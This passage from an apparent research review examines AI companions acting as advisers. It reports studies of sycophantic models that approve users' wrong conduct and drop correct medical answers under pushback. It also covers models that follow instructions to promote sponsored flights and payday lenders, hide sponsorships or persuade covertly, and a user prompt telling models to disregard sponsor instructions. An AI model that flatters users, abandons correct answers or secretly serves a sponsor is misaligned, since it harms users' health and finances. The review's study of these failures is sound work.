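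If warmth does lower accuracy, the cause may be the examples models learn from. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people often soften the truth or tell white lies to keep a relationship pleasant, so a model that learns to imitate warm conversation may learn to do the same. They suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of training examples matters. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, paired difficult, sceptical users with warm replies that calmed the conversation. Small models trained on these examples complied with harmful requests less often than models with ordinary warmth training, and they still sounded warm. However, Cheung and Yang measured refusals of harmful requests, and a model that refuses those may still tell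 a sad user the wrong dose.

### Agreement in a neutral voice

A model can flatter people without sounding friendly. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. On average, the models approved of what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people who had answered similar requests. One set of questions consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a quarrel. The researchers chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

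The figures compare the models with strangers on Reddit, who have no reason to spare anyone's feelings. A human friend might also take the author's side more often than those strangers do. The figures show that the models are more approving than a crowd of strangers, but they don't show that the models are worse than a loyal friend or relative.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test the effects of such approval. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a single reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people had one short chat with a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives. Those who got approving replies felt 25% more in the right in the live conversations, and 43% and 62% more in the imagined quarrels. They were also less willing to apologise or put things right, by 10% in the live conversations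 and by 21% and 28% in the imagined quarrels.

One reason may be that the sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or that person's point of view, a finding reported in an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025).

One of the experiments also varied the tone of the replies, which was either warm and human-sounding or neutral and machine-like. Tone had no significant effect on whether participants felt they were in the right or wanted to make amends, whereas having the reply take their side had a large effect. This is consistent with the findings of Ibrahim and colleagues. Cheng and colleagues changed the tone while controlling whether the reply took the participant's side, but warmth training can change a model's answers along with its tone. A friendly tone may do little harm unless the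 advice changes with it.

In another experiment, researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. The approving replies had much the same effect on both groups, so a reminder that the companion is a machine probably won't protect people from its flattery. Approval had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. A general assistant with a sober manner could therefore mislead some users more than a companion they expect to take their side.

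People also trusted the sycophantic models more, rated their replies higher and were more willing to use them again, which gives providers a commercial reason to keep the flattery.

These experiments dealt with quarrels, and the participants reported what they intended to do, not what they later did. A man who is told he was right to shout at his brother can't check that against a test result. Questions about drugs usually have a correct answer, so researchers can see whether a model replaces it with one the user would prefer.

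### Medical answers under pushback

In *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked ten models medical questions and then objected to their answers four times. The first objection expressed mild confusion, the second repeated the doubt or raised a related misconception, the third offered a personal story as a counterexample, and the fourth questioned whether an AI could be trusted. None had to include new medical evidence.

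The questions were of two kinds: 897 case reports that called for a diagnosis, and 1,000 research questions with the answer yes, no or maybe. These are the shares of first answers that six of the models kept through all four objections:

| Model | Kept its diagnosis | Kept its yes, no or maybe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 83% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81% | 50% |
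| GPT-4o | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 14% |

The models had no warm persona and were told in the later turns to be consistent, but many still gave in. Claude models gave in most at the first and mildest objection. Kim and colleagues noticed that Gemini models tended to acknowledge the user's concern and then restate their own view, while Claude models tended to acknowledge it and go along. Both used polite phrases, so courtesy alone didn't predict which models would give in.

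Kim and colleagues counted every changed answer as giving in, although changing an answer is sometimes right. But on the research questions, GPT-5 abandoned 88% of its correct first answers and only 68% of its wrong ones. Some of that difference may arise because models tended to answer "maybe" and then defend it, which is easy to do even when "maybe" is wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only model more likely to drop a wrong answer than a right one.

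The design probably overstates how often a real patient would get a model to abandon good advice. Few people object four times in a row with rising hostility, and another AI model, o4-mini, both wrote the objections and judged whether the answer had changed. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) defines giving in more strictly, counting a change under pressure only if the model first gave the correct answer and then moved towards the user's false claim, so dropping a wrong answer when the user objects does not count.

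Newer and larger models seem to do better, though they still make this mistake. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) tested 20 models and model variants on questions about ten patients' health records, under five levels of pressure. The small models generally failed more often as the pressure rose. The large ones were much more resistant, but even GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both released in 2026, occasionally gave in. In *MedPRESS* (2026), a set of 600 simulated conversations with insistent patients, models also frequently agreed with patients when it was unsafe to, and better instructions only partly reduced this.

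*SycoEval-EM* (2026) offers the most encouraging result for a friendly adviser. Simulated emergency patients pressed models for care that went against medical guidelines, and two models kept to the guidelines in every encounter, although their instructions asked them to be empathetic. The study did not measure how well the models communicated, so these two may have been firm without being especially kind. Still, an instruction to show empathy evidently doesn't force a model to give in.

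### Companions, long relationships and money

None of these experiments tested a companion app such as Replika or Character.AI. The warmth studies used general models that the researchers had modified themselves. Companion app providers may train their models quite differently, so the apps could give worse advice than the modified models did, or better advice if a provider has taken care over it.

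Warmth training also hasn't been tested directly on the newest general models. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the research up to October 2026 and found few comparable measurements for current releases. It does report Anthropic's own audit of sycophancy, which scores models from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and its predecessor, Opus 5, 1.77. These scores suggest that sycophancy is uncommon in Anthropic's tests, but they don't show what would happen if a developer turned Opus 5.5 into a romantic companion.

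A provider can also make a model more sycophantic by accident. In 2025, according to Wu and colleagues, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it too approving of users, then withdrew it. The company's standard evaluations had missed the problem, just as ordinary knowledge tests missed most of the damage in Ibrahim and colleagues' warm copies. To find out whether its companion gives sound advice, a provider has to test it in the kind of conversation its users have.

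These studies also don't test long relationships. Their longest conversations ran to a handful of exchanges, and most of the warmth tests consisted of a single question. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* describes a test of how ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude respond to different kinds of patient. The researchers asked only single questions, and they call for studies of how such effects build up over a conversation. Over a year of regular conversations, a companion's small tendency to agree with its user might grow, or the companion might get to know the user well and learn to disagree tactfully.

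The studies also don't cover personal finance. We can't simply apply the medical results to it, because a question about a loan often has no single correct answer and depends on how much risk the user can bear. Cheng and colleagues' findings on approval may be more relevant. A user who has already decided to put his savings into a friend's restaurant wants approval as much as information, and a sycophantic model would probably approve.

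The accuracy tests also leave out one possible advantage of friendliness. They gave the friendly and neutral versions of a model the same facts, but people may tell a companion things they would keep from a stranger. If a man tells his companion that he drinks every night, it has a reason to warn him about his sleeping tablets. A more accurate assistant would have no reason to give that warning if he didn't trust it enough to mention his drinking.

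## Whose interests does the assistant serve?

Nobody profited from the mistakes the friendly models made in those experiments, but a provider has less reason to correct bad advice that makes it money. An assistant could describe a loan's interest rate accurately and still fail the man with the credit card debts if it left out a cheaper loan because a lender was paying the provider.

### How providers earn money

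Subscriptions create the mildest conflict of interest. A subscriber pays the same monthly fee whichever credit card the assistant suggests, so the provider has no reason to prefer one bank. The provider does want the customer to keep subscribing. Good advice usually helps with that, but Cheng and colleagues found that flattery does too.

Some providers also gain when people use the assistant for longer, because longer use leaves more room for advertisements and may persuade free users to upgrade. These providers may gain less from a short answer that ends the conversation, such as "Yes, take it with food", even when that is all a user needs to know about a tablet.

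Advertisers pay to reach users at a useful moment, such as just after they ask about debt. A lender's advertisement below an honest answer may tempt the user, but the user can still read the answer. The user is worse off if the advertiser's money also affects what the assistant writes.

Referral fees conflict most with good advice, because the provider earns them only if the user takes the product. The best advice about a loan is sometimes not to borrow, which earns the provider no fee. Counsellors are not allowed to accept commissions for referrals, for much the same reason. A feature that lets users apply for a credit card inside the chat, like the one OpenAI has described, would make such fees easy to collect, though the provider might choose not to charge them.

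Personal data can help a provider select advertisements or train its next model, so the provider may want users to disclose more than their questions require. This conflict is hard to spot from outside, since a companion that asks about a user's drinking might be gathering data or checking whether his sleeping tablets are safe.

Large providers tend to combine several of these sources of income. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) describes advertising as one part of a business that also sells subscriptions, services for companies and access to its models. The company can therefore earn money in different ways from two people who ask the same assistant the same question.

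### Advertisements in ChatGPT

On 31 August 2026, less than 200 days after launching advertising in ChatGPT, OpenAI announced that it was earning from it at a rate of $1 billion a year, from tens of thousands of advertisers. OpenAI says the ads help keep a free version available to its more than one billion weekly users. By October the programme covered 89 countries, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

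The advertisements appear on the Free and Go plans. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, reports that OpenAI selects them by the topic of the current conversation, not by past chats or stored memories. If the man asks tonight about combining his credit card debts, the advertisement can reflect that question but not what he said about his divorce last month. This limit protects him much less if he also brings up the divorce tonight.

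ChatGPT's advertising system converts the conversation into search queries and numerical codes, then looks for ads that closely match them. A language model also uses the chat to suggest candidate ads. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, adds that the system infers what the user wants from several messages and then runs an auction among advertisers.

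ChatGPT's advertising system runs separately from the system that writes its answers. According to EconoTimes, this means a fault in the advertising system doesn't delay the reply. The separation also protects the advice, because an advertiser who wins the auction buys a space and has no say over the answer. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) cites an outside audit which found that ChatGPT shows advertisements below its answers, apart from the generated text.

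In August, Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* that the company now accepted some advertisements in both fields and had changed its advertising rules four times since March. Users who rely on a company's own policy to keep lenders' or clinics' advertisements out of their conversations can't be sure that the policy will last.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) notes that Google has shown desktop users advertisements in AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, since May 2025, and extended them to eleven more countries by that December. Anthropic's personal finance feature has no advertisements.

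People who rely on a chatbot for support have particular reasons to worry about advertising. *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where four queer participants assessed an imaginary free chatbot that chose advertisements based on what users disclosed about their relationships, mental health and money. They feared that it would show casino advertisements to people with gambling problems and steer people in debt towards predatory lenders. They also thought users would be unable to tell whether a recommendation was made out of care or for commercial reasons. The chatbot was hypothetical, but other researchers have since tested the debt example on real models.

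### A model of a divided adviser

A small model helps to show when a conflict of interest will change the advice. Suppose an assistant gives a weight *w*, between 0 and 1, to its provider's revenue, and the remaining 1 − *w* to the user's benefit. It has to recommend one of two loans. The worse loan costs the user an extra *L* dollars and earns the provider an extra *R* dollars. The assistant recommends the worse loan when

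*w* × *R* > (1 − *w*) × *L*

or, rearranged, when *w* is greater than *L* / (*L* + *R*).

If the worse loan costs the user $200 more and earns the provider $50 more, the assistant recommends it only when *w* exceeds 200/250, or 0.8. An assistant that weighed the two sides equally would recommend the better loan. If the worse loan earns the provider $600 more, the threshold drops to 200/800, or 0.25. An assistant could then give the user's benefit almost three times the weight of the provider's revenue and still recommend the worse loan.

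The extra revenue can be larger than the user's loss because it doesn't have to come from that loss. A lender might pay $600 for a new customer who will owe it interest for years, even though he would have paid a competitor nearly as much.

There are two ways to ensure that the assistant recommends the better loan. A strict duty of loyalty would require *w* to be zero, so that the assistant gave revenue no weight. A ban on referral fees would reduce *R* to zero without changing *w*. A regulator would find the ban easier to enforce, because payments leave records.

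The model is harder to apply to health. Nobody can easily put a dollar figure on the withdrawal symptoms of a man who stops his antidepressants too quickly, and an assistant that did so would be making a controversial judgement on his behalf.

### What trust adds

A user loses money on a bad recommendation only if he follows it. Suppose an assistant recommends the worse loan to 1,000 people, and each person who takes it loses $200 and earns the provider an extra $50. If 20% take it, they lose $40,000 in total and the provider gains $10,000. If 60% take it, their losses rise to $120,000 and the provider's gain to $30,000.

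Trust doesn't change the threshold for *w*, because it multiplies both sides of the comparison equally. But it makes the same bias three times as harmful to users and three times as profitable for the provider. A slightly biased companion that people have confided in for a year can do more damage than a badly biased assistant that they don't trust.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how much a chatbot can raise the share of people who choose a promoted product. The researchers asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose one book to keep from a real catalogue. They had marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored in their own records. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

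| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

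The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

Participants choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Putting sponsored books first in a chat raised that rate only slightly, and not significantly more than putting them first on the search page. When the chatbot argued for the sponsored books, participants chose them far more often. This supports keeping advertisements out of an assistant's answers, although the experiment did not test advertisements placed below an answer, where ChatGPT puts them.

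The experiment doesn't show that persuasion left anyone worse off. The sponsored books were no worse on average than the rest, since the researchers had chosen them at random. When participants could swap their book for a dollar, those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. A persuasive chatbot could presumably do more harm with loans, where one product can be plainly worse than another and the buyer may not find out for years.

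Salvi and colleagues had participants use the chatbot only once, for a small purchase, and did not test whether people follow a companion's recommendations more than a stranger's. People might, but a user who knows a companion well may also notice when it suddenly starts praising a bank.

### When a good reputation protects users

A provider that steers its users badly may lose them. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* that a platform's survival often depends on users having a good experience. To include this in the model, suppose a subscriber is worth $240 a year to the provider and leaves if he discovers the bias. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, 22.3% of participants noticed a bias when the chatbot promoted books openly. At that rate, the provider would lose about $54 in expected subscriptions for each biased recommendation and gain only $50, so it would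 do better to be honest.

Covert promotion, however, leaves a profit of $15, because only 14.6% of people noticed a bias when the chatbot was instructed to hide it, which lowers the expected cost to about $35. If the extra revenue is $600, the risk of losing a subscriber barely matters, whether or not the promotion is hidden. Reputation therefore gives users the least protection with the products that earn the company the largest fees, which probably include mortgages and investments.

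These calculations assume that everyone who notices a bias will leave. People attached to a companion may stay anyway, just as some people keep a disappointing financial adviser because he is an old friend.

Automation removes another safeguard, the user's chance to reconsider before a recommendation takes effect. In a Stanford policy brief on conflicts of interest, Genasci Smith, Wu and King describe AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks with very little human involvement. If an assistant only recommends a loan, the user can wait a day or ask his sister. When an agent has permission to apply for the loan itself, nearly all its recommendations take effect.

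### Does it help to tell the user?

Disclosure is the usual remedy for a conflict of interest, and Erickson's proposal for loyal assistants relies on it. But in Salvi and colleagues' experiment, a warning and visible labels reduced the choice of sponsored books only from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Many participants who saw the labels still didn't identify the promoted books when the researchers asked about bias. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people didn't connect a "Sponsored" label with bias in the chatbot itself.

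Disclosure might even make matters worse. A broker who has admitted to a commission may feel that he has done his duty and can now push the product harder. His client may take the admission as a sign of honesty, or may worry that refusing the product would look like an accusation. A chatbot has no conscience, but its designers might treat a disclosure label as permission for a stronger sales pitch. The effect on the client could be more serious with a companion, because a user may not want to seem distrustful of something he regards as a friend.

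After the experiment, the researchers told participants which books had been sponsored and let them reconsider whether to take the dollar instead of their book. Most people who had kept their book still chose to keep it, but the overall share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in each of the three groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot. The search group's 1.2-point drop was not statistically significant.

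A disclosure is more useful when the person reading it can act on it. A borrower who reads only "A lender pays us" knows to be careful but not what to be careful about. Adding "and this loan costs $200 more than the cheapest one you qualify for" gives the borrower a reason to choose differently. A provider that wanted its disclosures to work would have to include that comparison, and might lose the sale as a result.

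### Models with instructions to favour a sponsor

Wu and colleagues tested whether models would recommend a worse product when their instructions favoured it. They told 23 models to act as a travel site's booking assistant and to give priority to airlines that paid the site a commission. They worded this as a suggestion so that each model could still put the customer first. Each model then chose between a sponsored flight and another that cost roughly half as much.

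All but five of the models recommended the more expensive flight in more than half of trials. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

In another test, the customer asked to book a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Many models brought up a sponsored flight anyway. On average, they failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight, though they did not invent facts about either flight. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never disclosed the sponsorship, but it also almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably. An assistant can therefore do well on one measure and badly on another, so testing only one would be misleading.

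In the most worrying test, a user in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the model had instructions to promote payday lenders, which make short, very expensive loans, when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended these lenders in at most 1% of trials, while every other model did so in more than 60%.

*ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, objects that the models were following instructions, as we normally want them to, and that the experiment is no evidence that ChatGPT or Gemini steers its users in practice. The second point is correct, but the experiment does show how models behave if a company asks them to favour a sponsor, and users can't normally see whether a company has asked.

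The blog also objects that Wu and colleagues equate the best flight with the cheapest, when a rich traveller might prefer to pay more for a better airline. Wu and colleagues partly guarded against this by picking the sponsors at random for each trial, so the more expensive airline was not always the more luxurious one. They accept that travellers care about more than price. The objection is much weaker for payday loans, since a person who can't pay his rent probably wouldn't pay more for a loan to get better service.

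### The size of the commission hardly matters

Wu and colleagues also fitted a more detailed version of the model above to the choices of the AI models they tested. This version has separate weights for the user's benefit and the company's revenue, plus a term for an AI model's general tendency to recommend the sponsor. Most of the AI models responded to the flight's cost relative to the user's wealth. They responded more weakly and less consistently to the commission.

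Maier and colleagues repeated this part of the study with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old and cheap model. When they raised the commission from 1% to 20%, the rate of sponsored recommendations changed by at most 7 percentage points. When they raised the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000, the rate rose by about 80 points.

These results mean the simple model describes a calculating adviser better than it describes a chatbot. A 1% commission on a $1,350 ticket is $13.50, while the customer pays about $750 more than for the cheaper flight. A calculating adviser would recommend that ticket only if *w* were above 0.98. GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended the sponsored flight in 71% of trials where the customer had $5,000. It followed the instruction to favour sponsors even though the site would have earned almost nothing from it.

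A chatbot may mislead a customer for any commission, however small, whereas a human salesman might not bother for $13.50. A company could therefore cause its users large losses for very little gain, perhaps without noticing. Capping commissions would protect users of such a chatbot less than it does in the simple model, unless the cap was low enough that the company stopped writing the instruction.

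The strong effect of wealth on what models recommend matters for assistants with access to bank accounts. Models that avoid recommending flights poorer customers can't afford are protecting them to some extent. But an assistant that knows a customer's wealth could also use it to work out how much it can get a richer customer to overpay.

### What users can do about it

Maier and colleagues repeated the main experiments on twelve models, ten with openly available weights and two from OpenAI. On average, the ten open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials when the replies were classified with the AI model that Wu and colleagues had used. Classifying the same replies with two other models gave 65% and 71%.

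They then added a short request to the customer's message. The averages for the ten open models were:

| What the customer added | Sponsored flight recommended |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 46.9% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% |
| First put every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% |

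For the two OpenAI models, asking for a table cut the rate from 53% to zero. Changing the company's own instructions was less effective. When the researchers told GPT-4o to consider only the customer's interests, it still recommended the sponsored flight in 26% of trials.

The two requests that worked best go beyond asking for honesty and tell the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, which leaves it very little to decide. This works for choosing between flights on similar schedules, but not for a question about antidepressants, where no single number identifies the right answer, or for a loan that looks cheap in its first year but becomes expensive in its second.

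Asking the models to act as independent advisers was the least effective request. Two of the open models recommended the sponsored flight about as often as before, or slightly more often. That is discouraging for users of companions, who may well expect a friend to be honest when asked to take their side.

The results for payday loans were less encouraging. The ten open models promoted a lender in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200. Maier and colleagues counted any reply that named a lender or mentioned payday loans, so a warning against such loans would have counted as promotion. They read 30 replies and estimated that this inflated the figure by less than 2%. They argue that a person in financial distress is in no position to shop around, and that only safer model training will help. However, they tested their extra requests only on flights, so nobody yet knows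 whether asking for a table of alternatives would also keep lenders out of the replies.

It would in any case protect a companion's users poorly. The man would have to suspect that his companion was taking a lender's side, and know what to ask, when he is worried about money and has turned to the companion for comfort.

### Is an adviser without needs disinterested?

An AI adviser can easily serve someone else's interests even if it has none of its own. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the models gained nothing from the commission but usually favoured the sponsor, because a company had asked them to. These results undercut the argument, made by supporters of the expert friend, that an AI has no reason to cheat anyone because it doesn't need money.

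Much therefore depends on whom the assistant has been set up to work for. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) cites earlier tests by Wadi and Ma that varied this for an AI shopping agent. Wu and colleagues similarly told their models to put the customer first, the company first, or both equally. Most models moved in the intended direction, but often only part of the way. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended the sponsored flight more often whatever the instruction, in many cases more than 90% of the time, even when told to consider only the customer. A provider that tells a model to act in the user's interest still has to check that it does.

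An assistant can also pass on a bias that its provider never asked for. Many assistants fetch information through outside tools, and the people who run those tools can insert paid results. In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues examined 101,363 open tool servers and found signs of advertising on 0.57% of them. Of the advertisements they found, 9.3% carried an explicit sponsored label. Such labels seem to matter more to AI agents than they did to the people choosing e-books. Research at Columbia Business School found that shopping agents picked products more often when a page marked them "Overall Pick" and less often when it marked them "Sponsored", an adjustment they can't make if the label is missing.

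An assistant's recommendations can be biased even when nobody pays for them. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) checked the financial advisory firms that AI models recommend against American regulatory records. When two open models answered without searching the web, 39.4% of the firms they named had at least one disciplinary disclosure, such as a criminal charge or a regulator's sanction. Models tend to name large firms, which have more disclosures because they employ more people, but firm size alone would account for a rate of only 14.8%. The models may know these firms because people write about them a lot, including when they get into trouble. With web search the pattern reversed, so in this case better information corrected a bias that removing a conflict of interest could not have.

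Human advisers can be sincerely wrong in a similar way. Suppose researchers send actors with cheap, diversified portfolios to financial advisers, and the advisers tell them to switch to expensive funds that pay commission. If the advisers hold the same funds in their own pensions, they probably believe what they say, and removing the commission would leave much of the bad advice in place. Advice needs checking even when the adviser means well or has no intentions at all.

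Having no needs gives an AI adviser one advantage. A provider can remove a sponsor from a model's instructions in a minute, whereas a broker with a mortgage will still want his commission even if his firm tells him not to. A model can also decline to promote a harmful loan when its instructions name the lender, as Claude 4.5 Opus did. And an AI is much easier to audit. An actor can visit a human adviser only once or twice before the adviser grows suspicious, but a researcher can put the man's question about his credit cards to the same model a thousand times, with and without a paying lender, and count how often the answer changes. To do this for a real companion, the researcher would need the provider's instructions and a list of who pays the provider.

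## How users fare when one assistant fills both roles

To learn whether a companion's users end up healthier, better off or less lonely, researchers have to follow them over time and compare them with similar people who used something else. An audit can show how often the companion recommends the wrong loan, but it doesn't measure these outcomes. Researchers have run comparison trials on therapy chatbots, medical questions and loneliness, but none tested an assistant that was both friend and adviser for months, so most of the evidence covers one role at a time.

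### People with nobody else to ask

For many users, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is a long wait for care. Grohol cites a national study in which only 18.5% of American psychiatrists could take new patients, and the median wait for an in-person appointment was 67 days. About 65% of counties outside metropolitan areas have no practising psychiatrist. In a World Health Organization survey of high-income countries, between 36% and 50% of serious cases of mental illness had received no treatment in the previous year.

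Some people who can't get an appointment already confide in an AI companion. According to Grohol, people tell companions about past trauma, health worries and feelings of hopelessness that they have kept from their doctors, partners and closest friends. Confiding helps them only if the companion can do something useful with what they tell it.

### A therapy chatbot that users treated almost like a friend

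In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) tested whether Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College, could help 210 adults who had depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Therabot used methods from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts. The researchers gave 106 of the adults Therabot for four weeks, with a daily prompt to use it, and let them keep it for another four weeks without prompts. The other 104 went on a waiting list.

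Symptoms fell more among Therabot's users than among people on the waiting list in all three groups, after both four and eight weeks. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) gives average reductions of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety, and 19% for concerns about weight and body image. These figures are the users' total improvement, without subtracting any improvement on the waiting list. Some people on the list presumably got better too, so Therabot's own effect on depression was probably smaller than 51%.

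Users spent an average of about six hours with Therabot, some of it in the middle of the night. Their ratings of trust and collaboration were similar to those patients give human therapists. Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, had not expected people to "almost treat the software like a friend". Nearly three quarters of the Therabot group were having no other treatment.

The trial shows that people can bond with a chatbot and get better, but it doesn't show that the bond caused the improvement. Everyone in the treatment group used the same Therabot, and isolating the bond's effect would have required a second version that taught the same exercises less warmly. People on a waiting list also have little to do and little reason to expect improvement, which can make almost any treatment look good by comparison. Heinz and colleagues say future trials should test Therabot against an active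 alternative and against a similar amount of time with a human therapist.

Staff also protected Therabot's users, a safeguard that companion apps may lack. They intervened 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, or about one action for every four users. At the same rate, a provider with a million such users would have to act more than 260,000 times.

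Staff corrected some of Therabot's replies, including ones that gave medical advice. Therabot was therefore meant to be a warm listener with only one advisory job. The results are encouraging for closeness within a single professional role, which human therapists also allow. They are much weaker evidence about a companion that comforts a man after his divorce and also tells him whether to stop his antidepressants.

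### What people do without the assistant

A companion that kept the two roles separate would decline to answer some questions, so it matters where users would take those questions instead. There is little direct evidence on this, and the closest experiment removed access to AI altogether.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 American ChatGPT users who were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. They randomly assigned about half to go without them for two weeks and the rest for one day. Software blocked more than thirty assistants so that people couldn't switch to another one.

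Participants who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than the others by a tenth of a standard deviation. This small effect would move a typical person from the 50th to roughly the 46th percentile for loneliness. They also met more people in person and felt better supported, but their mood and general well-being didn't change significantly. The difference in loneliness remained among the 442 people who answered a survey two weeks after the experiment ended.

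When the researchers asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed, 42% described little or no change. About 8% said they had asked friends, family or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to AI. The question was open-ended, so more people may have done so without mentioning it.

The experiment suggests that some users of a more limited companion would ask a person instead. But most participants used ChatGPT mainly for work, and someone who confides in a companion every night might have turned down the $40. If his companion declined to answer, the man with the antidepressants could also copy his question into another chatbot within seconds, and that chatbot would have no information about his divorce or his drinking.

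A user might also search the web. A trial that compared chatbots with whatever people normally use at home suggests that this may not leave the user any worse off.

### Good answers that users couldn't use

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios written by doctors. In one, a student suddenly gets a very severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to consult one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to use their usual methods. Most of this last group searched the internet or relied on what they already knew.

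On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models failed to get much of this information from them, naming a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and choosing the right action in fewer than 44.2%. People who weren't assigned a model chose the right action about as often as those who were, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as the model users' odds.

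Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two people described nearly identical symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds to three quarters of conversations, but many users left it out of their final answers. The models suggested 2.2 conditions on average, only a third of which were correct, and users were poor at identifying the correct ones.

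Users who feel close to a companion might leave out less information, but only up to a point. The participants were describing a fictional patient, so embarrassment can't explain much of what they left out. They probably didn't know which details mattered. Similarly, a man might tell his companion everything about his divorce but never think to mention a herbal remedy that interacts with his tablets.

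Closeness might also make the suggestions harder to judge. Two participants appeared to assess the model as they would a person, and one explained that it "seemed pretty confident". A user who has trusted a companion for a year may rely on such impressions even more, though the trial did not test this.

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and current models are much more capable. But even a better model can't take an unmentioned symptom into account unless it asks about it. The trial also casts some doubt on tests that replace patients with AI. When another model played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, far more often than the human participants did, and the simulated results barely predicted the human ones. Several of the studies of sycophancy in medical advice used simulated patients of this kind.

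*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer and much larger trial of what happens when the assistant asks the questions. In it, 13,917 Fitbit app users described their own symptoms to one of five versions of a Google chatbot, assigned at random. One version let users lead the conversation, and the other four drew out more information through follow-up questions or a longer conversation.

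The researchers compared the chatbot's suggestions with diagnoses that some participants had received from a clinician. They counted a case as correct if the clinician's diagnosis was among the chatbot's top five. The four versions that questioned users were about 28% more accurate on average than the one that let users lead. Versions that followed a doctor's standard list of questions were right in 78% of cases, and versions that chose their own questions were right in 72%, but this difference was not statistically significant.

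Breda and colleagues also found the chatbot more accurate than clinicians who read the same conversations. The clinicians couldn't ask their own questions, so this isn't a comparison with a visit to the doctor.

These results suggest that providers can fix part of the problem Bean and colleagues found. A companion that asked about other medicines before answering would probably give the man better advice than one that waited for him to bring them up. But every participant in the Google study used AI, and the study measured the chatbot's diagnoses, so it can't show whether participants understood the advice, followed it or recovered any faster.

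### Loneliness and dependence

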